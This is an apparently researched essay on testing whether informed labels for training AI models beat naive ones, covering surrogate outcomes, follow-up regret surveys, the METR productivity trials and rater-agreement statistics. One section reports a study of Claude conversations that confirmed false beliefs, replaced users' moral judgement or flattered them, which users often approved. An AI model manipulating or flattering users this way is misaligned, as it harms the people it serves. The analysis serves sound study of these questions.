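Suppose 300 of 1,000 people are lonely, and 200 of those use a chatbot, while only 100 of the other 700 do. The chatbot has no effect on anyone. A year later, 80% of the people who were lonely still are, and 10% of the others have become lonely. Of the 300 chatbot users, 170 (160 + 10) are now lonely, or 57%. Of the 700 non-users, 140 (80 + 60) are lonely, or 20%. The chatbot seems to have nearly tripled the rate of loneliness.

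In this example, comparing only people who began equally lonely would remove the error. Folk and Dunn had repeated measurements, so they could account for earlier loneliness, and they asked about events such as a breakup or a move. They couldn't measure everything that might make someone both lonelier and more likely to open a chatbot, such as a slow falling-out with a friend. The result appeared on a single question about emotional isolation, but chatbot use did not predict a later decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

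The same error can affect labels. If informed raters mark down replies to people in serious trouble, because such replies are harder to get right, low labels will go with bad outcomes even if every reply was equally good. The labels would seem to predict what happened to users, but would only reflect which users had the worst problems.

### Ratings and results for teachers and doctors

Outcomes that don't rely on self-reports, such as exam results or deaths, can't be skewed by people telling researchers what they want to hear. Researchers compared ratings with such outcomes long before chatbots, and an American military college provided unusually good conditions for doing so.

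The US Air Force Academy assigns students to professors at random and requires them to take later courses that build on the first ones. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the academy's records on 10,534 students to estimate how much each introductory calculus professor raised marks in that course and in the later ones. All students took the same exams, and the professors divided the marking by question, so a lenient professor couldn't raise only their own students' marks.

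Students gave better evaluations to professors whose classes did well in the introductory course. When Carrell and West ranked the professors, evaluations had a correlation of 0.36 with results in that course but −0.31 with results in later courses. The professor who ranked last for later results was sixth best in student evaluations. Less experienced professors tended to get better results in the first course and worse ones afterwards, and Carrell and West speculate that this is because they taught more closely to the exam.

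Student evaluations resemble naive labels because students fill them in before they know whether they can use what they learned. An informed rater who saw real consequences might not have done better, because those consequences could have been measured too early. For example, a dean could have ignored the evaluations and judged professors by their students' marks in the introductory exam. Those marks are objective, and students were assigned at random, but professors who ranked high on them tended to rank low on later results (correlation −0.68).

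The negative correlations are less certain than they look. They compare rankings of estimated effects, but Carrell and West's underlying model gives a much weaker relationship between a professor's effects on current and later marks, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.15 and not significantly different from zero. For each of the six evaluation questions they report, higher scores went with worse later results, but only three of these relationships were significant at the 5% level. The safer conclusion is that neither good evaluations nor good current marks were evidence of good later results.

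A well-known study of patients seems to support the same conclusion, but its design is weaker. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults and followed some of them to see who died. The most satisfied patients had a 26% higher mortality rate, according to a summary by Advisory Board (2012), a health care research company. If trying to satisfy patients led doctors to provide pleasing but harmful care, relying on patient ratings would be dangerous.

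However, the study did not randomly assign patients to be more or less satisfied. Very ill people may see their doctors more often, get to know them better and rate them more highly, and they are also more likely to die. A modest difference in illness could produce the whole result. Suppose 1% of healthier patients and 10% of seriously ill patients die during the study. If 10% of the less satisfied patients are seriously ill, 1.9% of that group will die. If 15.5% of the most satisfied patients are seriously ill, 2.4% of them will die, which is 26% more, even though satisfaction caused none of the deaths.

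Researchers can adjust for illness only as well as they can measure it. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), which shares three authors with the first study, acknowledges that critics thought that study had adjusted too little. It adds that the first study recorded few deaths, which made its estimates imprecise. The first study is therefore weak evidence that satisfying patients harms them, though it better supports the point that an objective outcome doesn't make up for the lack of random assignment.

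### Using early measures in place of late ones

If the outcome that matters takes years to appear, a developer can't wait for it before training the next model. Medical researchers have the same problem and often use a surrogate outcome, an early measure that stands in for a late one, as blood pressure does for strokes. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues combine several early measures into a surrogate index, a single prediction of the late outcome.

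For career advice, the late outcome might be having a better job after a year, and the early measure might be applying for a job within a month. Say past records show that 40% of people who applied within a month had a better job a year later, compared with 10% of those who didn't apply. In a new trial, 50% of users apply after receiving replies chosen by naive labels, and 40% apply after replies chosen by informed labels. The predicted success rates are:

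naive: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

informed: 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%

The prediction is available after one month instead of a year, and it favours the naive labels by 3 points. It is valid only if the labels affect the late outcome entirely through the early measure. Once we know whether someone applied, knowing which labels were used to choose their advice must not change our estimate of their chance of success. In symbols, P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S), where Y is the late outcome, S is the early measure and T is the user's group.

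That condition fails if informed labels favour advice that leads to fewer but better-chosen applications. Suppose 60% of the applicants in the informed group get a better job, instead of the usual 40%. The group's true success rate is then 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%, so the informed labels are better by 5 percentage points, and the early measure led to the wrong choice. This failure is especially likely with informed labels, which are meant to reward qualities that don't show up straight away.

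The Air Force Academy results show that a plausible surrogate, marks in introductory calculus, can fail badly as an early measure of professors' effects on marks in later courses that require calculus. Professors affected both sets of marks by similar amounts. But Carrell and West estimate that only about 2% of the variation in professors' effects on later marks came through their effects on introductory marks, with the rest coming from something the first exam didn't measure.

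A surrogate is also reliable only if the old records behind it still apply. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) uses a model to predict, from a finished conversation, the probability that the user will return. It compares assistants by having simulated users continue 1,500 openings taken from real conversations. This gives every conversation an estimate of a rare outcome, so follow-up would take much less work. But the predictor was trained on conversations with existing assistants, and a new assistant might use the same warm phrases without giving the help that used to come with them. The simulated users can't reveal this because they have no real lives that the advice could affect.

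Developers can test a surrogate on an older trial in which the late outcome is already known. They check whether people in one group did better in the end than people in the other group who had the same early result. In the career example, applicants in the informed group would succeed 60% of the time and applicants in the naive group 40%, so the surrogate would fail the test. The test can't be done until the late outcome is known, and a surrogate that passes for one pair of assistants may fail for the next. A developer who relies on early measures would therefore need to keep following some users for the full year, including users of each new model.

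## Asking users again later about satisfaction and regret

A developer can ask users later how they feel about the advice they received. Someone who 'left a job on that advice may earn less a year later and still be glad they left, though judged by income alone, the advice would look like a failure. If informed labels serve users better, people who received the replies that informed raters preferred should be more satisfied, or have fewer regrets, than people who received the replies that naive raters preferred.

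Users' later reports of satisfaction and regret can be used to test informed labels only if the labels came from someone other than the user, such as an expert who read the chat. If the label is the user's own hindsight rating, the later answer repeats the same judgement, and a match shows only that the user is consistent.

### When to ask, and about what

The best time to ask is soon after an event that could reveal whether the advice was good, such as the user switching on a television they bought because of it. If a developer asks before the user has learned anything new, the answer will be another naive label. The user may also have forgotten the chat if the developer waits too long.

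BITE, the follow-up system from *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, uses a browser extension to look for such events. The extension uses a language model to sort a user's chats into nine topics, such as travel and shopping, and immediately asks for ratings on a five-point scale. It then checks the emails the user opens in Gmail. If an email has the same topic as an earlier chat and shares enough words with it, BITE shows the user the old exchange and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

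BITE divides the number of different words that the chat and the email share by the number of different words in both together, and asks the follow-up question only if the result is above 0.5. A chat with 300 different words and a receipt with 100 can score at most 100/300, or 0.33, even if every word in the receipt also appears in the chat. So a short receipt can't trigger the question after a long chat. The question can also come too early. In the researchers' example, a student gets it when she receives a booking confirmation for a trip, before she has travelled. The researchers call the email a proxy and don't claim it proves that the user acted on the chat.

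Some users never reach the event that triggers the follow-up questions. For example, a shopper who is wrongly told that no television has 8K buys nothing and gets no receipt. The developer should therefore also question a random sample of users on a fixed date, regardless of what they did.

The wording matters as much as the timing, because people can regret a purchase for reasons that have nothing to do with the advice:

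| What happened | Outcome | Decision, given what the shopper knew | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant wrongly said the set had 8K | Bad | Reasonable | Bad |
| The assistant correctly said the set lacked 8K, but the shopper bought it anyway | Bad | Poor | Good |
| The assistant was right about the set, but this one broke | Bad | Reasonable | Good |
| The assistant wrongly said the set had 8K, and the shopper never noticed | Fine, as far as the shopper knows | Reasonable | Bad |

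The developer can separate these cases by asking the shopper how the television turned out, whether buying it was sensible given what they knew then, and how good the advice looks now. Asking whether they followed the advice also helps.

The Decision Regret Scale, the best-known questionnaire on regret, doesn't make these distinctions. Jamie Brehaut, Annette O'Connor and colleagues published it in 2003 for patients looking back on medical decisions. Patients rate five statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree): that the decision was right, that they regret it, that they would make the same choice again, that it did them a lot of harm, and that it was wise. The researcher reverses the scores for regret and harm so that a higher number always means more regret, then averages the five, subtracts 1 and multiplies by 25 to get a score from 0 to 100. Someone with scores of 4, 4,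 5, 2 and 3 after the reversal has an average of 3.6 and a regret score of 65.

The total score combines harm, which is an outcome, with how wise the decision was, and none of the scale's statements are about advice. A developer who uses the scale should report responses to each statement separately and add questions about the assistant.

### Regret that people act on

Returning a purchase takes more effort than saying you regret it, so people are less likely to do it out of politeness or to please a researcher. Liang and colleagues counted returns as regret in their shopping experiment.

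However, people who regret a purchase return it only if the refund is worth the trouble. A shopper who would be $70 better off with the refund than with a television will return the television if repacking and posting it costs $20 in time and money, but not if it costs $100. Two shops with different return policies could therefore have very different return rates after giving the same advice. Shoppers also return things for unrelated reasons, such as finding a lower price elsewhere. And some decisions, such as resigning or sending an angry message, leave nothing to return.

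A compromise is to give people's answers real consequences. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers about AI tools in early 2026. The median participant claimed they would give up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month. METR (2026) considers this weak evidence and suggests actually taking the tools away from some respondents. A developer could likewise ask shoppers for the lowest payment they would accept to give up the television, and then carry out some of the exchanges. Shoppers who exaggerated their regret would risk losing a television they wanted to keep.

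### The BITE trial

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, once immediately and again an average of 44 hours later. Trust was the only rating that changed significantly.

| Rating | Rose at follow-up | Fell at follow-up | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
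| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Clarity had 29 falls and no rises, a split that chance would almost never produce if the conversations were independent, yet the result was not significant. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and their p-values for clarity and harmfulness match its usual approximation when only four and three pairs of scores differ, respectively. They therefore seem to have compared averages for each participant. This is sensible, because one person's conversations aren't independent, but it leaves very little data.

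Even the result for trust is fragile. A common correction for running five tests requires a p-value below 0.01, and the trust result doesn't meet it. If all eight people had come to trust the answers less, the result would still be compatible with only 63% of users doing so. These eight were also unusual. They were all under 35, most were students, and 69% of the captured use was homework, so their responses can't show how people feel about career advice a year later.

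The trial also lacked a group that rated the same chats twice without any triggering event. One participant said the repeated questions made them more aware of the assistant's overly affirming manner, so the questions themselves may have lowered some ratings.

The interviews are more informative about why people change their minds. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and a colleague explained that it had been repealed. The participant confirmed this elsewhere and lowered the rating. Another read several papers after discussing a school project and raised the ratings for relevance and accuracy. A developer should ask what prompted each change, since a rating that falls because the user learned a new fact is better evidence than one that falls because the user has become generally more critical.

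### When users don't find out

A far larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people gave Claude, Anthropic's assistant. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's judgement, such as those where Claude confirms a false belief, gives a moral verdict that replaces the user's own, or writes a personal message that the user sends unchanged. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 graded how serious these risks were in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It rated the risk to the user's beliefs as severe in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Severe risks to values and actions were rarer.

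The approval figures come from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. In this sample, the researchers compared conversations with a moderate or severe risk to those in which the user seemed to have been affected.

| What the conversation could distort | Approval when there was a risk | Approval when the user seemed affected |
|---|---|---|
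| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Values | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Users approved of conversations that put their judgement at risk, which is a reason to distrust naive labels. Approval was lower among users who seemed to have acted on distorted values or on Claude's advice, so experience may correct some of those labels. However, much of that drop comes from how the researchers found the cases. The signs of distorted values and actions often included expressions of regret, as Sharma and colleagues point out, and someone who has just written "I should have listened to my own intuition" is unlikely to press thumbs up.

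The finding of high approval for distorted beliefs has a similar weakness. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which usually come from satisfied people, so the study doesn't show what share of misled users remain satisfied. But it found some who did, and they had apparently lost money or relationships because of their beliefs. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret.

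These cases limit later satisfaction as a criterion because people regret bad advice only if they discover it was bad. The shopper finds out that the screen lacks 8K by looking at it. But someone whom an assistant has convinced that their colleagues are spying on them may treat each new event as further proof, and would still praise the conversation a month later. If an informed rater had correctly marked that conversation down, the criterion would count the label as an error. Waiting longer wouldn't help unless something contradicted the belief, so for such conversations the developer needs evidence from a source other than the user.

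Even Sharma and colleagues had no such evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the beliefs from the transcripts, so some of them may have been true. Its grades were within one level of human raters' grades over 95% of the time. But the scale had only four levels, and the researchers drew the line for the approval comparison between "mild" and "moderate", which are one level apart.

Another problem is that ratings are voluntary. Anthropic cautions that people who press the buttons may not be typical and are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, but only 1% of them press a button, compared with 4% of dissatisfied users. Both groups will give the same number of ratings, and approval will be 50%. Approval could also be higher for personal conversations than for coding just because grateful users press the button more readily after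 personal ones. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics, so the mix of topics probably doesn't explain it, but users with different needs may still rate differently within a topic. No user rated two alternative replies to the same request.

A reward model trained on more than these ratings may not match users' preferences exactly. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite distorting replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best from larger and larger sets. The share of distorting replies among its picks barely changed. The reward model favoured those replies less strongly than the thumbs ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably reject them.

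### Errors in looking back

Even a user who knows how things turned out may judge the advice unfairly. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated one reason in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). They described medical decisions and gambles to students, including everything the decision-maker had known, and asked how good the thinking was. The students rated the thinking more highly when the result was good. Those asked whether results should count said no, but the results still affected their ratings.

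Users know less than those students did, so they can learn something about the advice from a bad result. But a single result is weak evidence when it depends heavily on luck. If an assistant recommends a reliable television and one set in fifty breaks, the owner of a broken set may give the advice one star. The developer can reduce the effect of luck by averaging over many people who received similar advice.

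Memory causes other errors. After a purchase goes wrong, people often believe they had doubts from the start (hindsight bias). They may also remember a cautious suggestion as a firm promise. BITE shows users the original exchange, which corrects their memory of what the assistant wrote but not of what they thought at the time. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out hindsight bias. A developer could ask users to write down their expectations during the first conversation and show them these notes at follow-up. Hiding the original rating until users have given a new one would keep it from influencing the new rating.

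People also defend choices they can't reverse. Someone who resigned on an assistant's advice may find it painful to admit staying would have been better, and so remember the old job as worse than it was. Randomly assigning users to naive or informed labels doesn't always remove this error. If naive raters prefer bold advice, more users in the naive-label group will resign and have a decision to defend. That group could then report greater satisfaction even if the advice made their lives worse.

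Finally, many people don't answer. In the BITE trial, only 39% of conversations received a second rating. Suppose a developer has the same response rate, and 80% of those who reply are satisfied. The true satisfaction rate could be anywhere from about 31% (0.39 × 80%), if everyone who didn't reply was dissatisfied, to about 92%, if they were all satisfied. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow this range. The developer has to get answers from more of the people it contacts, for instance by paying a random sample of those who didn't reply to answer.

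### Programmers who thought they were faster

Some effects are hard to judge even for experts who answer honestly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports a trial of 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The researchers randomly allowed or banned AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24% before they started, and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when the tools were allowed.

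The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, and the programmers' estimate is well outside it. They had done the work themselves and were asked about something as concrete as time, but they did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken under the other condition. Someone who leaves a job likewise can't see the year they would have had if they'd stayed. They can report whether they are happy now, but they can only guess whether the advice made them happier.

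METR's later work suggests that newer tools probably save time, though it is harder to measure how much. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers the results unreliable because 30% to 50% of the programmers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The missing tasks probably include many with the largest savings, so the true speed-up was probably greater.

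METR's 2026 survey relied on self-reports from 349 technical workers. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, while their median estimates of how much it raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Seven people put the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been more realistic or may have overcorrected.

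Staff at Anthropic have reported even larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, while Anthropic's benchmark scores were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. One person's productivity isn't the company's rate of progress, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how far the staff were wrong. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff's answers as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions.

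A newer design avoids self-reports. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned one of two Claude models and spent eight hours making a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5, the newer model, took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Because everyone had the same task, participants could not withhold tasks they disliked doing with a weaker tool. A developer could use this design to compare assistants trained on naive and informed labels, at least for tasks whose results are easy to measure.

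### A rare loss that most users never see

Even if every user replies and accurately reports what happened, a developer can draw the wrong conclusion by counting how many are glad they followed the advice. Suppose an assistant can advise travellers to buy insurance or skip it. Compared with buying, skipping gives a benefit of 1 with probability 0.9, because most people only save the premium, and a loss of 20 with probability 0.1. The expected value of skipping is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so buying is the better advice.

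Suppose a rater learns how each uninsured trip turned out and compares that outcome with having bought insurance. In 90% of cases, the traveller came home safely and the rater prefers A. Each of these judgements is correct about that trip, but a reward model trained on them will learn that A is better.

The standard reward model described earlier uses the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. With enough data, its fitted probability of a rater preferring A matches the observed share:

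0.9 = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

r_A − r_B = ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The reward model therefore scores the worse advice higher by about 2.2. This difference would be the same if the loss were 20,000 instead of 20, because each comparison records only which option did better, not by how much.

Averaging scores would rank the options correctly if every rater used the same scale and the scale reflected the size of the loss. A would then average −1.1 and B would average 0. A five-star scale may understate large losses. If raters give four stars for the saved premium, three for the insured trip and one for the disaster, A averages 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 stars and still ranks above B, which averages 3. Asking people how much they would pay to undo the decision would come closer to a common scale, although rich and poor travellers would name different sums for the same harm.

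The developer could also keep the comparisons but show raters ten trips at a time. One loss among ten uninsured trips outweighs the nine gains, so an informed rater would prefer A only if none of the ten travellers suffered a loss. The chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The rater would prefer B in the other 65% of comparisons, and the reward model would score B higher by about 0.6. Ten trips are enough because losses are fairly common. If only one uninsured traveller in a thousand suffered a loss, and that loss were large enough to make A the worse advice, most groups of ten would contain no loss and raters would usually prefer A again.

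Estimating an average also takes a large sample. Option A's results have a standard deviation of 6.3, so the developer would need about 260 follow-ups to have an 80% chance of detecting that the average is below zero. With only 20, the developer would have a 12% chance of seeing no losses.

Missing replies can cancel the benefit of averaging. Suppose travellers who suffered a loss are a third as likely to answer as the others, perhaps because they are in hospital. They then make up 3.6% of the replies instead of 10%, and the average for A rises from −1.1 to +0.25. A developer who trusted that average would keep advising travellers to skip insurance.

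## Agreement within raters and among independent experts

Users may take months to learn how advice turned out, and some never reply to a follow-up. Experts can judge the advice on the day the assistant gives it, so a developer may prefer to check informed labels against their verdicts. The experts have to work separately and without seeing the labels. Even then, a match means little if the expert would judge the same advice differently the next day.

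### Giving the same label twice

To test whether raters are consistent, the developer shows them some answers they have already judged, after enough time for them to forget the original label, and counts how often the two labels match. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes Klaus Krippendorff's division of reliability into stability (a rater agrees with their own earlier judgement), reproducibility (different raters agree) and accuracy (a rater matches a known standard). It adds that poor stability harms both reproducibility and accuracy. When one of two answers is truly better, every reversal includes one wrong label, so if a rater reverses 30% of their choices, at least 15% of their labels across both rounds are wrong.

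A rater may reverse a label because they never had an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues (ICML 2026) distinguish four kinds of response and looked for examples in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases where someone gave an identical reply scores at least 15 points apart on different occasions.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Cases | Example |
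|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion but has to answer | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind | 14 | 87 and 54 for a non-committal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact | The task is faulty or the rater misreads it | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question |
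| Genuine preference | The rater's own values, which may still be unsettled | 1 | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement |

The researchers chose these cases because the scores differed, so the table doesn't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. The classification also depends partly on their view of which content could support an opinion.

A genuine preference should also stay the same when the wording changes. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that each annotator gave to differently worded versions of the same request. The scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. These figures come from only three pairs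 of requests, and the wording may not have been equivalent in every pair. In one pair, the first request asked how a security researcher would take an app apart without exploiting anyone, and the second came from someone who claimed to be studying the subject, so an annotator could reasonably trust one more than the other.

As mentioned earlier, Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the most inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. They measured inconsistency using different prompts on the same theme, not repeated questions. For each annotator, they divided the variation in scores across those prompts by the variation across random sets of that annotator's scores, and treated a high ratio as inconsistency. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm, so an annotator who gave 20 to a mild request and 95 to a severe one could count as inconsistent for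 distinguishing between them.

Annotators with high ratios also gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a sign that inconsistency makes labels more permissive. The difference could also arise because scores near 100 have little room to vary, which would make harsh annotators look consistent. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half of the pool flipped 17 majority verdicts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. Some of the flips may therefore result from changing the pool, regardless of which annotators are kept. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering improves a reward model.

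Real repeats take little work by comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That many repeats is enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful annotators. Someone who matches their earlier label on 16 of 20 repeats could have a true self-agreement rate from about 58% to 92%.

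A rater can pass the test and still be inaccurate, because mistakes can be as stable as correct judgements. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent marked 15 students' handwritten exams twice, a week apart. The intraclass correlation between the two sets of marks was 0.96, and no student's grade changed. But both times the agent gave higher marks than a human grader, and its consistency doesn't show whether the agent was too lenient or the human too strict.

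A rater can also be consistent on one part of a task and not on another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story. Months later, the expert divided the myths in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. Someone rating shopping chats might likewise flag the same doubtful sentence both times but call it a false promise one week and harmless exaggeration the next.

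### Correcting agreement for chance

Raters who are each consistent may still disagree with each other. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators to rate the similarity of pairs of AI answers and found that each annotator's ratings were highly stable, even when the two answers were shown in reverse order. Agreement between annotators was much lower on whether two answers had similar meanings (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.329) than on whether they had a similar form (0.606). Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two annotators' ratings of meaning were within one point of each other 81.5% of the time, but this is weak evidence of agreement because, on a five-point scale, people who mostly choose the middle scores will often be within a point of each other whatever they are rating.

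Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction for two raters who sort answers into categories. Suppose two experts each approve 80% of an assistant's answers. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of answers and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining 32% on which they agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

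If two experts agree on 85% of answers and would agree on 68% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.53. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that chance agreement depends on each rater's own frequencies. If one expert approved 80% of answers and the other only 40%, chance agreement would be 44%.

Two experts can agree on most answers and still rarely agree on which ones are bad. If each approves 95% of answers and they agree on 92%, their kappa is only 0.16. Out of 100 answers, both reject one, and each rejects four that the other approves. A developer who wants to catch rare dangerous advice would learn more from those counts than from the percentage or kappa.

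Agreement statistics also don't show who is wrong. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that annotators agreed 66% of the time on whether messages contained stigma, with a score of 0.40 on AC1, another chance-corrected measure. In one round, a new annotator joined and agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of messages, while the two experienced annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. A developer might drop the newcomer to restore agreement, but the newcomer could have noticed stigma that the others had learned to overlook.

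### Why agreement isn't accuracy

When experts disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree and all be wrong. Suppose three experts choose between two answers, each is right in 80% of cases, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least two of them are, in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. All three agree in 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of cases.

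Now suppose all three learned from a textbook that contains a mistake, which makes them all wrong on 15% of cases. On the other 85%, they are as accurate and independent as before. All three now agree on 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.52 = 59% of cases, but the majority is right on only 0.85 × 0.896 = 76%.

| Experts' errors | Each expert is right | All three agree | Majority is right | Unanimous verdicts that are right |
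|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 52% | 90% | 98% |
| Shared on 15% of cases, otherwise as above | 68% | 59% | 76% | 74% |
| Shared on 15% of cases, but fewer other errors | 80% | 86% | 84% | 83% |

Each expert is still 80% accurate overall in the last row, and the only change from the top row is that more of their errors coincide. Agreement rises by 34 percentage points, but the majority becomes less accurate. Hiring more experts who used the same textbook wouldn't help, because the majority could never be right on more than 85% of cases. If the informed rater also used that textbook, the experts would confirm the rater's mistakes.

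### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Statisticians have ways to estimate how accurate raters are from their labels alone. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method in 1979 and applied it to anaesthetists' assessments of patients. It starts by treating something like the majority verdict as the right answer for each case and counting how often each rater departs from it. It then re-estimates the right answers, giving more weight to raters who seem to make fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

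A simplified version shows where the information comes from. Suppose each expert is equally accurate on good and bad answers, and let a₁ and a₂ be the probabilities that two experts are right. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Three experts' agreement rates are enough to estimate their accuracies without knowing the correct answers, because the three pairs give three equations for three unknowns. If a is an expert's accuracy and every pair agrees on 68% of cases, the two experts' values of 2a − 1 multiply to 0.36 in each pair. Assuming the experts do better than chance, each value must be 0.6, so each expert is right 80% of the time.

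The result depends on the experts' errors being independent, meaning that once we know the right answer, knowing one expert's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. The textbook example breaks this condition. In the table's middle row, each pair agrees on 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.68 = 72.8% of cases, and the equations give each expert an accuracy of 84% instead of the true 68%. The wrong estimate also correctly predicts that all three experts will agree on 59% of cases, so the developer couldn't detect the error from their labels. With more experts, a shared error can cause small mismatches between the model and the data, but detecting them may take a large sample.

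Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that two medical tests are enough to estimate each test's error rates if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of disease. The two tests can give four combinations of results, and the proportions of the four sum to 1, so each population provides three independent numbers and the two populations together provide six. There are also six unknowns: the two rates of disease, and for each test, how often it misses the disease and how often it gives a false alarm.

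A developer could use two raters as the two tests, and answers from an old and a new assistant as the two populations. But the method assumes that errors are independent and that error rates are the same in both populations. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people accepted 41% of a model's wrong answers before the model was trained and 65% afterwards, so their error rates depended on which model they were judging. Splitting one assistant's answers randomly in half would avoid this problem, but both halves would then have the same share of good answers, and the method works only if the shares differ.

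These methods also assume that each case has a right answer. Ghafouri and colleagues object that preferences may not have one, since someone who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have no underlying opinion. A model will still estimate an accuracy for that person.

Some methods score raters without estimating the right answers. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that combines how often annotators agree with themselves and how often they agree with others. If the two count equally, an ordinary shopper who agrees 90% of the time both with themselves and with other shoppers scores 0.90. A shopper who has read the specification sheet, and agrees 95% of the time with themselves but only 40% with others, scores 0.68. If the others believe a false promise about 8K, the software will give the best-informed shopper the least weight.

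David Weiss and James Shanteau (2003) proposed a score that doesn't reward following the majority. It divides how much a rater's average scores differ between cases (discrimination) by how much the rater's repeated scores for the same case differ (inconsistency). Suppose a rater scores three chats twice and gives 5 and 4 to one, 3 and 3 to another, and 1 and 2 to the last. The averages are 4.5, 3 and 1.5, and their variance is 2.25. Discrimination is twice that, 4.5, because each chat has two scores. Inconsistency is the average variance within chats, 1/3, so the ratio is 13.5. Random scores would usually give a ratio near 1.

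The ratio corrects a weakness in the PluriHarms measure by crediting raters who see a real difference between two prompts. But it can't show whether a rater is responding to the right difference. Someone who scored chats purely by length would separate long from short every time and could get an extremely high ratio. Weiss and Shanteau regarded a high ratio as necessary but not sufficient for expertise.

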